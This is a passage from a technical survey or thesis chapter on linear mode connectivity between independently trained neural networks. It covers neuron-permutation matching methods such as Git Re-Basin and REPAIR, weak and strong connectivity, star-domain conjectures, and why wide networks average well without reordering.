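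$$M_1=\begin{pmatrix}1&2.1\\1.1&1.21\end{pmatrix}.$$

Keeping these units in order scores 2.21 and swapping them scores 3.2, so the program swaps them too. The overlap has risen from 2.31 to 3.21 and then to 4.2. Another pass changes nothing, so the search ends. The network halfway between A and the reordered B outputs $1.05x$.

Earlier methods worked from the first layer to the last and compared only incoming weights. In this example, they would keep the original neuron order in both layers. The first layer's incoming weights score 2.21 in the original order and 2.20 when swapped, and the methods would fix that layer's order based on this small difference before comparing any later weights. The midpoint would then output about $0.55x$.

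The third method, the *straight-through estimator*, searches for the reordering with the lowest loss at the midpoint:

$$\min_\pi\ L\big(\tfrac12(\theta_A+\pi(\theta_B))\big).$$

Gradient descent cannot do this directly because orderings are discrete. The method therefore keeps an auxiliary set of continuous weights $\tilde\theta_B$, initialized to $\theta_A$. At each step, it uses weight matching to find the reordering of $\theta_B$ nearest to $\tilde\theta_B$, and measures the loss halfway between $\theta_A$ and that reordered network. It then computes the gradient as if $\tilde\theta_B$ had been used in place of the reordered network, and updates $\tilde\theta_B$ with it. This method requires training data and needs the most computation of the three. It also found the best reorderings, though by a fairly small margin.

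### What matching connected

All three methods removed the barrier between MNIST networks with three hidden layers of 512 units, although activation matching did slightly worse than the others. With weight matching and straight-through matching, the test loss was lower between the two networks than at either one. When Ainsworth and colleagues merged five MNIST networks at once, the merged network had a lower test loss than any of the originals (0.073, against 0.111 or more) but slightly lower accuracy (98.3%, against 98.5% or more). Its probabilities were better calibrated, meaning that its confidence corresponded more closely to how often it was right. Better calibration can lower the loss without raising accuracy, so accuracy can fall slightly even when the loss barrier is zero.

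On CIFAR-10, neither VGG-16 nor ResNet-20 became linearly connected at standard width. The barrier shrank as the networks became wider and reached zero for very wide ResNet-20s, a first for two independently trained ResNets. Kiss, Muntag and colleagues (2026) note in *BUMP* that the zero barrier required networks 16 to 32 times the usual width and an unusual kind of normalisation layer. They trained 100 ResNet-20s at each of several widths and found that weight matching still left large barriers at standard and double width.

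The dependence on width makes it harder to conclude that separate runs reach the same solution. In the theorem about random weights, wide networks become connected before they have learned anything, because each neuron has so many possible partners that one is bound to be similar. Width may help trained networks in the same way. *Do We Really Need Permutations?* (2025) examines whether sufficiently wide networks need reordering at all.

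Weight matching lowered the barrier by 67% between standard-width ResNet-50s trained on ImageNet. Ainsworth and colleagues suspect that it would lower the barrier further for wider networks, since ImageNet is much more varied than CIFAR-10.

Git Re-Basin also reports merging networks trained on different data. The experiment split CIFAR-100 into two disjoint parts, one with 20% of the images from the first fifty classes and 80% of those from the other fifty, and the other with the reverse. A ResNet-20 trained on each part learned some classes better than others. After weight matching, a mixture of their weights had a lower test loss on all hundred classes than either network did. It was still worse than averaging the two networks' predictions or training one network on all the data. Its accuracy was unimpressive, so much of the improvement again came from better calibration. Even so, networks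 with different abilities can evidently be merged usefully, so successful merging is poor evidence that two runs learned the same things.

Matching connected the networks only after they had trained for some time. The earlier failure could be a limitation of the search, because the weights of barely trained networks contain little information that a matching algorithm can use. *Git Re-Basin* acknowledges concurrent work in which a reordering computed at the end of training connected networks at initialisation. *Do Deep Neural Network Solutions Form a Star Domain?* (2024) reports that this holds for fully connected networks, but that convolutional networks, which include the ResNets and VGGs here, often remain unconnected even after reordering.

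### Two perfect networks that no reordering connects

Ainsworth and colleagues also built two networks that solve the same task perfectly but have a barrier between them however their neurons are reordered. The inputs are points $(x_1,x_2)$ spread evenly over a square from −1 to 1 in each direction. The right answer is yes when $x_1<0$ and $x_2>0$. Each network has two hidden layers of two ReLU units and answers yes when its output is at least zero.

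Network A deals with $x_2$ in its first layer, where one unit computes $\mathrm{ReLU}(-x_2)$. The other unit computes $1-x_1$, which is never negative, so it passes on $x_1$ intact. The second layer then computes $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1)$. Network B does this in the opposite order, with $x_1$ first and $x_2$ second. Both end up with the same output everywhere on the square:

$$f(x) = -\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1)-\mathrm{ReLU}(-x_2).$$

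This is zero exactly where the answer should be yes, and negative elsewhere.

Each hidden layer has two possible orders, so B has four arrangements. In two of them, the midpoint between A and B outputs −1 for every input and so classifies every input as no. In the other two, the midpoint outputs $-2\,\mathrm{ReLU}\big((x_1-x_2)/2\big)$ and classifies an input as yes whenever $x_2$ is at least as large as $x_1$, which covers half the square instead of the correct quarter. All four midpoints are wrong on a quarter of the inputs.

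Reordering can move a neuron only within its layer, so it cannot move a step of the computation from one layer to another. The same construction should work inside much larger networks, for instance in ResNets, where some layers can pass their input along unchanged. So there are perfect networks that no reordering connects, and the architecture alone cannot explain why matching succeeds on trained ones. The explanation must lie in which solutions training favours. The counterexample does not refute Entezari and colleagues' conjecture, since SGD may almost never produce such a pair, but it shows that the conjecture has to be restricted to SGD solutions.

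The failures that Ainsworth and colleagues list also suggest that the success of matching depends on how the networks were trained. Matching failed for MNIST networks trained with SGD at too low a learning rate or with Adam at too high a rate. It also failed for VGG networks on MNIST and for ConvNeXt, an image classifier whose design gives it few permutation symmetries. How a training procedure leads to connected solutions remains unclear.

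For safety work, a barrier that remains after the best possible matching would not show that two networks behave differently, because A and B in the counterexample agree on every point of the square. They do compute different things at each stage, so someone who inspected only their first layers would find different features.

### Why a failed search disproves little

When a search fails to connect two networks, either no suitable reordering exists or the search missed it. Entezari and colleagues raised this problem in 2021, and Ainsworth and colleagues concede that it makes the conjecture practically impossible to disprove for any network of realistic width, because no one can check as many as $10^{55109}$ arrangements.

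The choice of algorithm can greatly affect the result. On the ImageNet networks, an earlier method that matches layers in a single pass produced a midpoint with 1.4% accuracy. Ainsworth and colleagues' weight matching reached about 7% when limited to one pass and 51% when run until nothing changed. Someone who tried only the earlier method could have concluded that the two networks had almost nothing in common.

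Weight matching is good at finding an exact match when there is one. In a handful of tests, Ainsworth and colleagues shuffled a network's neurons, and the algorithm undid the shuffle perfectly within three or four passes. If two independently trained networks differed only in the order of their neurons, the algorithm would probably find the match. Its failure to do so at standard width is therefore decent evidence against the strictest reading of "the same endpoint", identical weights up to reordering. It is much weaker evidence against a shared basin, because the reordering that minimises distance may not minimise the barrier.

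The conjecture is also hard to refute because it doesn't specify how wide the networks must be. A supporter can attribute any failure to the networks being too narrow, and this reply is strongest for networks small enough to search exhaustively. Ainsworth and colleagues leave open whether their methods miss good reorderings of narrow networks or whether such networks differ by something other than a reordering. They suspect that permutations are only part of the explanation. Kiss and colleagues note that later work on transformers uses a broader class of symmetries.

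### Shrinking signals in averaged networks

A barrier can also remain after good matching because averaging two networks weakens the signals inside the resulting network. *REPAIR* identified this problem while resolving a contradiction between earlier results. In 2020, a sophisticated matching method had left a barrier of 16 percentage points between ResNet-18s on CIFAR-10, yet Ainsworth and colleagues removed the barrier between wide ResNet-20s with several methods, one of them arguably simpler than the 2020 method.

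The difference was in the normalisation layers, which keep a network's signals at a steady scale. ResNets normally use BatchNorm, which relies on averages over the training data and freezes them when training ends. Ainsworth and colleagues had replaced it with LayerNorm, which computes new averages for every input.

To see why this matters, consider a neuron in the first layer. Let $X_1$ and $X_2$ be its values before the nonlinear function in the two matched networks, as the input varies. At the midpoint its value is $(X_1+X_2)/2$. If $X_1$ and $X_2$ have the same variance and correlation $\rho$, then

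$$\mathrm{Var}\Big(\frac{X_1+X_2}{2}\Big)=\frac{1+\rho}{2}\,\mathrm{Var}(X_1).$$

Perfectly matched neurons would have a correlation of $\rho=1$, and averaging them would lose no variance. In practice the correlation is typically about 0.4, so the averaged neuron keeps only 70% of the variance. These losses seem to compound across layers, although the calculation is not rigorous for later layers. If every layer kept 70%, less than 3% would remain after ten layers. In averaged VGG and ResNet-50 networks, the variance in the last layers was less than a tenth of its normal value. In a 35-layer fully connected network it fell almost to zero, so the last layers responded to every image in nearly the same way.

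LayerNorm partly prevents this because it restores the scale of the signals as the network runs, which BatchNorm can't do because its averages are frozen. *REPAIR* rescales and shifts each neuron of the averaged network so that its mean and standard deviation match the average of those in the two original networks. About 5,000 training images are enough to estimate the adjustments. The table gives the accuracy of the midpoint between matched networks before and after this correction.

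| Networks | Images | Before correction | After correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | CIFAR-10 | 66.0% | 94.1% |
| ResNet-20, 8 times as wide, BatchNorm | CIFAR-10 | 32.3% | 94.4% |
| ResNet-20, 8 times as wide, LayerNorm | CIFAR-10 | 90.3% | 93.2% |
| ResNet-18 | ImageNet | below 1% | 41.1% |
| ResNet-50 | ImageNet | below 1% | 56.5% |
| ResNet-50, twice as wide | ImageNet | below 1% | 64.2% |

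The original ResNet-18s scored 95.5% on CIFAR-10, so the correction nearly eliminated that barrier at an ordinary width. It also removed most of the effect of depth. Averaged MNIST networks stayed above 90% accuracy up to 27 layers with the correction, but only up to 6 layers without it. The ImageNet barriers remained substantial, at 20 percentage points of test error for ResNet-50 and 13 for the wider version.

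These successes only partly support the conjecture. Rescaling changes the weights, so the corrected network no longer lies on the straight line between the two originals, and the barrier along that line is as high as before. The same applies to Ainsworth and colleagues' 67% reduction on ImageNet, because they recalculated the BatchNorm averages after mixing the weights. Still, the correction only adjusts each neuron's scale and offset and teaches the network nothing new. Its success means that the averaged network had kept much of what the originals had learned, in signals too faint for later layers to use. *Model Merging* (2026), an account of methods for combining networks, still gives mismatched activation statistics as a reason barriers can remain after good matching.

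### What weight matching lines up

The correlation of 0.4 suggests that matched neurons are far from identical. In *Analysis of Linear Mode Connectivity via Permutation-Based Weight Matching*, Ito, Yamada and Kumagai (2024) measured how much matching reduces the distance between two networks' weights. The reduction was only about 7% for VGG-11 and ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10, and 18 to 20% for fully connected networks on MNIST and a similar dataset of clothing images.

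If only distance and curvature near the endpoints mattered, matched networks this far apart should still have a barrier between them. Singh and colleagues' curvature formula gave reasonable barrier estimates for split copies of ResNet-20. A closely related approximation predicts a barrier of 7.5 between Ito and colleagues' matched ResNet-20s, but the measured barrier at the midpoint was 0.17. Weight matching must therefore do something more specific than bring the weights close together.

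Ito and colleagues compared independently trained networks by breaking each weight matrix into simple parts with the singular value decomposition, $W=\sum_i s_i\,u_i v_i^\top$. Each part responds to one direction $v_i$ in the layer's input and produces an output in the direction $u_i$, with a strength given by the singular value $s_i$. Reordering neurons changes only the directions. In the hidden layers, networks trained from different seeds had nearly the same strengths, so they differed mainly in the directions.

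Weight matching aligned mainly the strongest directions. Ito and colleagues scored the alignment of two networks on a scale where 1 means that all their directions coincide. The score was close to 0 before matching and rose to at most about 0.2 for VGG-11 and ResNet-20, but it was higher for the strong directions alone. The inputs to a hidden layer also lie mainly along its strong directions, so two layers can give similar outputs even if most of their weights differ.

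Suppose two matrices each have one singular value of 10 and 300 singular values of 1, with no overlap between their singular directions. The distance between them is $\sqrt{800}\approx 28.3$. Aligning only the strong direction reduces the distance by 13%, to $\sqrt{600}\approx 24.5$, even though the two matrices now give the same output for any input along that direction.

On this account, two runs share less than they would if one were a reordered copy of the other. Both have the same few strong directions, which carry most of the signal, but they differ in many weak ones. Ordinary test images reveal little about the weak directions. These might matter more for unusual inputs, but Ito and colleagues did not test this.

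Kiss and colleagues provide independent evidence that a network can benefit from the weights of another network matched to it. In ResNet-20s 16 times the standard width, moving one network's weights a tenth of the way towards those of the matched network raised test accuracy by 0.18 percentage points on average. Moving them towards the same network without matching lowered accuracy by 0.07 points, and moving them equally far in a random direction made almost no difference. The gain is small, but it depends on the other network being trained and having its neurons in a compatible order.

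Activation matching aligns the strong directions in much the same way as weight matching, but straight-through matching does not align them. Ito and colleagues used a later version of straight-through matching, which also searches for a low loss at the midpoint. For ResNet-20 it left a barrier of 0.12, similar to the 0.17 from weight matching, but the distance between the networks did not fall and the alignment score for the strong directions was 0.01. The search had found an order in which the average of the two networks had a low loss, without aligning their shared features. A low barrier is therefore better evidence of shared features when the matching method does not use the loss.

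## One reordering for whole runs and for many networks

Matching experiments usually compare two networks at a time, but a claim that all runs end in one basin covers many networks. Suppose networks B and C can each be reordered to have a barrier-free line to network A. The line between the reordered B and the reordered C can still cross a barrier. Similarly, in an L-shaped valley, the ground is level from the corner to either end, but the straight line between the two ends crosses the hillside. Another reordering of C might connect it to B but lose its connection to A.

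Three networks, A, B and C, with two hidden neurons each, are enough to show the problem. Each neuron's incoming weights can be drawn as an arrow of length 1 in a plane. A's arrows point at 0° and 180°, B's at 60° and 240°, and C's at 120° and 300°. Matching pairs up the arrows that are closest in direction. A and B match in their original order, and so do B and C. But A's first arrow is 120° from C's first and only 60° from C's second, so A and C match only if C's neurons swap places. Averaging two arrows that are 60° apart keeps 87% of their length, and averaging two that are 120° apart keeps 50%. If the networks can still do the task after the smaller loss of signal but not the larger, every pair can be connected by reordering neurons, but no fixed order for each network connects all three pairs.

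### Weak, simultaneous and strong connectivity

Sharma, Kwok and colleagues separate three claims in *Simultaneous linear connectivity of neural networks modulo permutation*:

- *Weak connectivity* holds for a set of networks if, for any two of them, some reordering $Q(\theta_1,\theta_2)$ of the second removes the barrier: $B\big(\theta_1,\ Q(\theta_1,\theta_2)\,\theta_2\big)\approx 0$. With networks A, B and C, each of the three pairs may use a different reordering.
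- *Simultaneous weak connectivity* concerns sequences of networks, such as the successive states of a training run. A single reordering must connect run A to run B at every step. A third run C may still need one reordering to match A and another to match B.
- *Strong connectivity* holds if each network has a single reordering $Q(\theta)$ that works with all the others: $B\big(Q(\theta_1)\,\theta_1,\ Q(\theta_2)\,\theta_2\big)\approx 0$. A, B and C each get one order, and all three lines between them must be free of barriers.

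The networks with the arrows have weak connectivity but not strong connectivity. Strong connectivity implies weak connectivity, because applying the same reordering to two networks does not change the barrier between them.

The claim that all runs share one basin requires strong connectivity across nearly all of them. According to Sharma and colleagues, the evidence before 2024, including Entezari and colleagues' theorem about random weights, supported only weak connectivity. Entezari and colleagues' formal conjecture requires even more than strong connectivity. Strong connectivity does not make the low-loss region convex, because it covers only the lines between trained networks. The midpoint between networks A and B need not connect to the midpoint between C and D.

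### One reordering for two whole runs

To test simultaneous connectivity, Sharma and colleagues trained pairs of VGG-16 networks on CIFAR-10 from different initial weights, with LayerNorm in place of BatchNorm. They reordered the second finished network in each pair to match the first, then applied the same reordering to every earlier state of the second run. The error barrier was then between 3 and 8 percentage points at every stage of training, compared with around 70 points between the finished networks without reordering. They saw similar results for ResNet-20 at four times the usual width, and on MNIST, SVHN and CIFAR-100.

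They call such networks "essentially" connected, but a barrier of 3 to 8 points exceeds the 2% that Frankle and colleagues allowed for noise. The low barriers at the very start of training are also uninformative, because untrained networks perform at chance and their average can hardly do worse.

The same reordering also worked for other networks in the two basins. Sharma and colleagues copied each run partway through training and finished the copies with new data orders. Copies of the same run stayed connected to each other if they split after about epoch 5. For those copies, the reordering that matched the two original runs also matched a copy of one to a copy of the other, even though the search had not used the copies. This was not guaranteed, because two networks can each connect to a third without connecting to each other, so the result is good evidence that a reordering can map one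 whole basin onto another.

In a third experiment they pruned both networks over many rounds, removing 20% of the remaining weights each time. The reordering that matched the two full networks also aligned the pruned ones at each round, and gave lower barriers than matching the pruned networks directly. The second network could also use the first network's pattern of deleted weights, as Adnan and colleagues also found. It reached full accuracy with as little as 7% of its weights left when it was reordered and then retrained with that pattern from an early point in training. Without the reordering, its accuracy fell short at every level of pruning.

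These experiments also showed that weight matching can miss reorderings that exist. When applied to partly trained VGG-16s, it failed to find a good reordering before about epoch 80 of 150, even though the reordering found at the end of training gave low barriers at those earlier epochs. The algorithm relies on large weights, which emerge only as training proceeds. It could align the layers nearest the input sooner than the later ones.

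A run's sensitivity to its data order is a separate matter from whether it can be matched to an independent run. With a low learning rate, copies of VGG-16 split at initialisation stayed connected, but neither weight matching nor activation matching connected independent runs. With a higher learning rate and no weight decay, a barrier separated copies split at initialisation, yet activation matching connected independent runs throughout training. The first result could be another case of the search failing to find a permutation that exists, but the second shows that runs can be matched even when their data order decides which basin they reach.

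### Matching networks before they are trained

In *Random initialisations performing above chance and how to find them*, Benzing, Schug and colleagues (2022) trained two fully connected networks for five epochs and matched their neurons by activation. They then used this matching to reorder the second network's initial random weights, and averaged them with the first network's initial weights. For networks with two hidden layers of 2,048 neurons, this untrained average classified Fashion-MNIST, a dataset of clothing images, significantly better than chance. Averaging more than two initialisations in this way improved the result further.

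The reordering brings in information from training, so these results do not establish that the endpoint is decided before training begins. A layer of 2,048 neurons has 2,048! orders, so choosing one can convey about 19,600 bits. Benzing and colleagues also found reorderings that worked about as well without training the networks. They chose the order for which moving from one network towards the other should lower the loss, a search that also uses the training data. The averaged network's ability may therefore come largely from the choice of order rather than from anything the two random networks had in common.

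The same reordering works at both the start and the end of training, which is the better evidence that the outcome is decided early. Neurons that pair well across the finished networks were already useful pairs at the start, and 50 or 100 training steps were enough to find such a reordering. This fits Frankle and colleagues' result that copies of LeNet ended up connected even when they split at initialisation.

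In convolutional networks, however, averaging the reordered initial weights gave results no better than chance, and a clear barrier usually remained between the trained networks after matching, even when they were wide. The barrier grew at high learning rates, close to the point where training becomes unstable. Benzing and colleagues suggest that SGD then reaches solutions that differ by more than a reordering, though they too could not search every order.

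Sharma and colleagues likewise found that a reordering computed at initialisation did not lower the barrier between their finished networks. For VGG-16s, a reordering computed by weight matching at around epoch 10 worked almost as well on the finished networks as one computed at the end. So for these networks, the correspondence between two runs can be found from the weights early in training, but not before training starts. This agrees with the splitting experiments, in which copies with identical initial weights could still end in different basins.

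### Three networks at a time

To look for strong connectivity, Sharma and colleagues trained three networks, A, B and C, reordered A and B separately to match C, and measured the barrier between the reordered A and B. This barrier fell as VGG-16 and ResNet-20 became wider, but it remained much higher than when they matched A and B directly. Matching directly and matching through C also produced different reorderings, which did not become more alike with width. They conjecture that strong connectivity holds for sufficiently wide networks. Their results are consistent with this but do not show it at any width tested. Greater width also lowers the barrier between directly matched pairs.

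Ito and colleagues ran the same kind of test with two matching methods, using A as the reference. The table compares the barrier between A and a network matched to it with the barrier between B and C, each matched only to A. All values are rises in loss at the midpoint, and a negative value means the midpoint had a lower loss than the ends.

| Network | Images | Weight matching: A and B | Weight matching: B and C | Straight-through: A and B | Straight-through: B and C |
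|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-11 | CIFAR-10 | 0.04 | 0.14 | 0.06 | 2.17 |
| ResNet-20 | CIFAR-10 | 0.17 | 0.29 | 0.12 | 1.69 |
| Fully connected | Fashion-MNIST | −0.18 | −0.17 | −0.34 | 0.02 |
| Fully connected | MNIST | −0.03 | −0.03 | −0.04 | 0.02 |

The straight-through results for VGG-11 and ResNet-20 are a measured example of the L-shaped valley. B and C each had a low barrier to A, but the barrier between them was more than ten times as high. Weight matching did far better because it lines up the networks' strong directions, and if B and C both share A's directions, they also share each other's. Straight-through matching does not line up these directions, so its reorderings of B and C need not be consistent with each other. Even with weight matching, accuracy midway between B and C fell by 7 points for ResNet-20 and 10 for VGG-11.

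In *Linear Mode Connectivity between Multiple Models modulo Permutation Symmetries*, Ito, Yamada and Kumagai (2025) confirmed that methods designed for pairs can fail to bring several networks into one basin. They extended straight-through matching to search for reorderings of several networks at once. After reordering, the average of all the networks had nearly the same test loss as the originals, and the barrier between every pair was small. This is the most direct evidence so far for strong connectivity, but it covers only the groups of networks they matched, and their search used the loss.

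Another way to coordinate the reorderings is to make them consistent around a cycle. As *Model Merging* describes, matching A to B, B to C and C back to A with Git Re-Basin's method does not return A's neurons to their original places, and the resulting network lies in a different basin from A. The arrows at the start of this section do the same: A's first neuron matches B's first, which matches C's first, which matches A's second. The thesis presents an algorithm, C²M³, that instead finds one reordering $Q_X$ of each network $X$ into a common order. The reordering from A to B is then $Q_B^{-1}Q_A$, and a trip around all three networks cancels out:

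$$\big(Q_A^{-1}Q_C\big)\big(Q_C^{-1}Q_B\big)\big(Q_B^{-1}Q_A\big)=I.$$

Strong connectivity also assigns one order to each network, so it requires this consistency. But consistency alone does not remove barriers, because randomly chosen orders would also satisfy the equation.

### One network connected to all the others

Sonthalia and colleagues propose a weaker claim in *Do Deep Neural Network Solutions Form a Star Domain?* A star domain is a set with at least one central point from which a straight line to any other point stays inside the set. The L-shaped valley is a star domain with its centre at the corner. They conjecture that, in sufficiently wide networks, some central network has a barrier-free line to every other solution once that solution's neurons are reordered. The lines between the other solutions may still cross barriers.

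If all solutions shared one basin, every solution would be central, so the conjecture adds something only for networks too narrow to have a single basin. The 2024 preprint made this explicit by stating that a star domain appears at some fraction of the width needed for a single basin. The published version states only that some width is enough, although it still argues that a star domain appears at a smaller width than a single basin. It also proves a version of the conjecture for networks with one hidden layer, no nonlinear function and a single input. As such a network widens, the probability that a randomly chosen solution is central approaches 1.

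To find a central network in practice, they first train up to 50 ordinary networks. They then train a candidate as follows:

1. At the start of each epoch, use weight matching to reorder every ordinary network to match the candidate.
2. At each step, pick one of these networks and a random point on the line between it and the candidate.
3. Compute the loss at that point, and move the candidate to lower it.

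This resembles Garipov and colleagues' search for a bent path, except that all the paths share one corner. For ResNet-18, the finished candidate had almost no barrier to the 50 networks used to train it. The better test is its barrier to networks not used in its training, which the table compares with the barrier between two ordinary networks after matching.

| Network | Images | Barrier, two ordinary networks | Barrier, central and new network | Training loss, ordinary | Training loss, central |
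|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | CIFAR-10 | 0.38 | 0.08 | 0.001 | 0.001 |
| VGG-19 | CIFAR-10 | 1.28 | 0.34 | 0.001 | 0.059 |
| ResNet-18 | CIFAR-100 | 2.91 | 0.76 | 0.004 | 0.005 |
| DenseNet | CIFAR-100 | 6.92 | 3.74 | 0.006 | 0.635 |
| ResNet-18 | ImageNet | 5.95 | 2.79 | 0.711 | 1.380 |

The central network always had the lower barrier, and for ResNet-18 on CIFAR its barrier was still falling when Sonthalia and colleagues stopped at 50 training networks. In Wide ResNets its barrier was about a third of the ordinary barrier at every width, and only 0.004 at eight times the usual width. In most other cases its barrier was well above zero. On the harder tasks the central network also had a much higher training loss than an ordinary network, so it was hardly a solution itself.

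Even if the conjecture is true, training runs need not end in the same place. The central network is specially trained to be connected to others, and Sonthalia and colleagues expect that most ordinary solutions are not central. The networks around it can also compute different functions. Fifty ordinary ResNet-18s scored 77.3% on average on CIFAR-100, but averaging their predictions raised the score to 81.3%, so they made different mistakes.

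## Wide networks that connect without any reordering

Matching has worked best on very wide networks. The usual explanation is that a wide layer has more possible neuron orders, so a good one is more likely to exist. Ito et al. tested this in *Do We Really Need Permutations?* by leaving out the matching. They trained pairs of networks independently, averaged their weights without reordering the neurons, and repeated this at increasing widths. If wide networks connect even without matching, the number of possible orders can't be the whole explanation.

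### Averaging without matching

The experiments used a fully connected network with three hidden layers of 512 units for MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, and VGG-11 and ResNet-20 for CIFAR-10. The averaged network's accuracy rose steadily with width and came close to that of the original networks. The table gives average midpoint barriers for very wide networks, with and without weight matching. The loss barriers include a correction explained below.

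| Network | Images | Width | Accuracy lost (points), no matching | Accuracy lost (points), matched | Loss barrier, no matching | Loss barrier, matched |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected | MNIST | 16× | 0.5 | 0.0 | 0.013 | −0.003 |
| Fully connected | Fashion-MNIST | 16× | 2.5 | 4.9 | 0.056 | 0.155 |
| VGG-11 | CIFAR-10 | 16× | 1.3 | 7.0 | 0.066 | 0.177 |
| ResNet-20 | CIFAR-10 | 32× | 2.7 | 5.1 | 0.087 | 0.173 |

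Two of the unmatched barriers are slightly above the 2% that Frankle and colleagues allowed for noise. Matching increased the average barrier in three of the four cases, although results varied a lot between pairs. Widening also removed the barrier on CIFAR-100.

The researchers then shuffled one network's neurons at random before averaging, and accuracy stayed high. This check is useful but adds little new evidence, because independently trained networks already have their neurons in unrelated orders.

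The loss barriers depend on a correction to the networks' confidence. A classifier's last layer gives each class a score $z_i$, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{\beta z_i}}{\sum_j e^{\beta z_j}}.$$

The constant $\beta$, the inverse temperature, is normally 1. Changing it doesn't affect which class scores highest, so accuracy stays the same, but a larger $\beta$ makes the network more confident. The averaged networks usually ranked the right class first but with too little confidence, and their test loss stayed above the originals' even when the networks were very wide. The researchers chose $\beta$ using 20% of the test images and measured the loss on the other 80%. The barrier then approached zero as the networks widened.

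Like the rescaling in *REPAIR*, this correction moves the averaged network off the straight line between the original networks. A loss barrier remains on the line itself. The accuracy results do not depend on $\beta$, but the VGG-11 and ResNet-20 results rely on recalculated BatchNorm averages.

### Two solutions side by side

The explanation for these results concerns the hidden layers. Write $f_\ell(\theta)$ for the output of layer $\ell$ in a network with weights $\theta$. In sufficiently wide networks, the researchers found that approximately

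$$f_\ell\big((1-\lambda)\theta_A+\lambda\theta_B\big) = (1-\lambda)^\ell f_\ell(\theta_A)+\lambda^\ell f_\ell(\theta_B).$$

When two networks satisfy layerwise exponentially weighted connectivity, averaging their weights equally produces a network whose output at layer $\ell$ is the sum of the two original outputs at that layer, multiplied by $2^{-\ell}$. The averaged network therefore ranks classes in the same order as an ensemble that adds the two networks' scores.

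Widening the earlier two-unit network to four ReLU units shows how this can happen. Network A uses units 1 and 2 to compute $\mathrm{ReLU}(x)-\mathrm{ReLU}(-x)=x$, and its other weights are zero. Network B does the same with units 3 and 4. At the midpoint between them, every weight that either network uses is halved, so each pair of units contributes $x/4$ and the output is $x/2$. Doubling the output restores $x$. In the earlier example, where A and B used the same two units in opposite orders, the midpoint returned 0 for every input.

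The shrinking factor is also why $\beta$ needs correcting. With four layers of weights, the midpoint's scores are an eighth of the average of the originals' scores. If the right class leads by 8 points on average in a two-class problem, its lead falls to 1 at the midpoint, and its probability drops from 0.9997 to 0.73.

Two conditions are enough to produce the formula in a network without biases. One is that ReLU behaves additively, so that applying it to a mixture of the two networks' values gives the same mixture of their ReLU outputs. This holds for a neuron if its values in the two networks never have opposite signs, for instance because one of them is always zero. The other is *reciprocal orthogonality*, which means that each network's weights give no response to the other network's features:

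$$W_A z_B = 0 \quad\text{and}\quad W_B z_A = 0,$$

where $z_A$ and $z_B$ are the features entering the layer. If the formula holds at the midpoint for the previous layer, the next set of weights computes

$$\tfrac12(W_A+W_B)\cdot 2^{-(\ell-1)}(z_A+z_B) = 2^{-\ell}(W_Az_A+W_Bz_B),$$

because the two cross terms vanish. Additivity then carries the result through the ReLU, and the argument repeats at the next layer.

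The measurements support this account. As width grew, the averaged network's scores came to point in almost the same direction as the sum of the original networks' scores, and the cross terms shrank in every layer after the first. Most neurons in a wide layer hardly responded to any image, and those that did overlapped less between the two networks as width grew. When the researchers applied A's weights to the averaged network's features, they got nearly the same pattern as when A's weights were applied to A's own features. The averaged network had therefore kept A's features in a form that A's next layer could use, with little interference from B's.

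High dimension alone makes ReLU fairly additive. For two long random vectors $u$ and $v$, the cosine similarity between $\mathrm{ReLU}(u+v)$ and $\mathrm{ReLU}(u)+\mathrm{ReLU}(v)$ is about 0.93. The similarity was higher in the trained wide networks, which the researchers attribute to the networks having separate sets of active neurons.

Weight decay helps create that separation because it pushes training towards weight matrices that use few directions. When the researchers reduced it from 0.003 to 0.0001, large barriers returned in VGG-11 and ResNet-20 and neither condition held, so width alone is not sufficient.

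They also considered whether wide networks tolerate any change to their weights. Moving a wide network's weights in a random direction, by the distance to its partner's weights, did almost no harm. But random noise of a fixed total size is spread over many weights and leaves the hidden features nearly unchanged, whereas the features of two independently trained networks differ. If wide networks tolerated any change, the loss at the midpoint would also be low without any change to $\beta$.

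If the two networks' scores add, a low barrier requires very little agreement between them. When both networks classify an input correctly, the right class has the highest score in each, and so also in the sum. The averaged network can therefore be wrong only where at least one of the originals is wrong. If each errs on at most a fraction $\varepsilon$ of inputs, the average errs on at most $2\varepsilon$. This holds however the two networks reach their answers, so two accurate networks with different mechanisms could connect if each had enough unused capacity for their scores to add.

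The experiments do not show that the networks had different mechanisms. In the four-unit example, A and B use the same method in different places. The averaged networks were also not perfect ensembles, because they were slightly less accurate than the originals, while ensembles usually beat their members. Still, the result means that we can't infer a shared solution from a low barrier, at least for very wide networks trained with strong weight decay.

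### Features that blend at every layer

Other connected networks agree more deeply. Zhou, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Going Beyond Linear Mode Connectivity*, examined the hidden layers of two kinds of connected networks: copies split early in training, and independent networks after matching. They define *layerwise linear feature connectivity* as the property that, for every layer $\ell$ and every $\lambda$ between 0 and 1, some positive number $c$ satisfies

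$$c\,f_\ell\big((1-\lambda)\theta_A+\lambda\theta_B\big) = (1-\lambda)f_\ell(\theta_A)+\lambda f_\ell(\theta_B).$$

Mixing the weights then has the same effect as mixing the features, apart from scale. If the property holds at the output layer, the $2\varepsilon$ bound on error follows as before.

Zhou and colleagues measured the cosine similarity between the two sides of this equation for fully connected networks, VGG-16 and ResNets on three image datasets. It was close to 1 in nearly every layer whenever the two networks were linearly connected, and much lower for independently trained networks that had not been matched. The original networks' features still differed, so identical features do not explain the result.

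At the midpoint, two solutions lying side by side would pass this test too, since the constant $c$ can absorb the factor $2^{-\ell}$. A quarter of the way from A to B, however, linear feature connectivity mixes the features in the ratio 3 to 1 at every layer, while the exponential formula gives 81 to 1 at the fourth layer. Zhou and colleagues also tested the quarter points, and the similarity remained close to 1. They usually found $c$ close to 1, whereas the exponential formula would make it 8 at the midpoint in the fourth layer of a network without normalisation.

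Their explanation also starts from ReLU additivity, but the second condition is *commutativity*:

$$W_Az_A+W_Bz_B = W_Az_B+W_Bz_A, \quad\text{or equivalently}\quad (W_A-W_B)(z_A-z_B)=0.$$

The sum stays the same if the networks exchange features before applying their weights. Zhou and colleagues prove that additivity and commutativity together imply linear feature connectivity with $c=1$, and they find that both conditions hold approximately in connected networks. The second form of the equation helps explain why matching works, because weight matching makes the first factor small and activation matching makes the second small. Neither factor has to be zero for the equation to hold, since the differences between the weights can map the differences between the features to zero.

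Commutativity and reciprocal orthogonality cannot both hold in a working layer. If both held, the right-hand side of the first equation would be zero, and the two networks' own signals would have to cancel. *Do We Really Need Permutations?* reports that commutativity almost never held for its unmatched wide networks. A low barrier can therefore arise in two incompatible ways, which cannot be told apart from the loss on the line alone.

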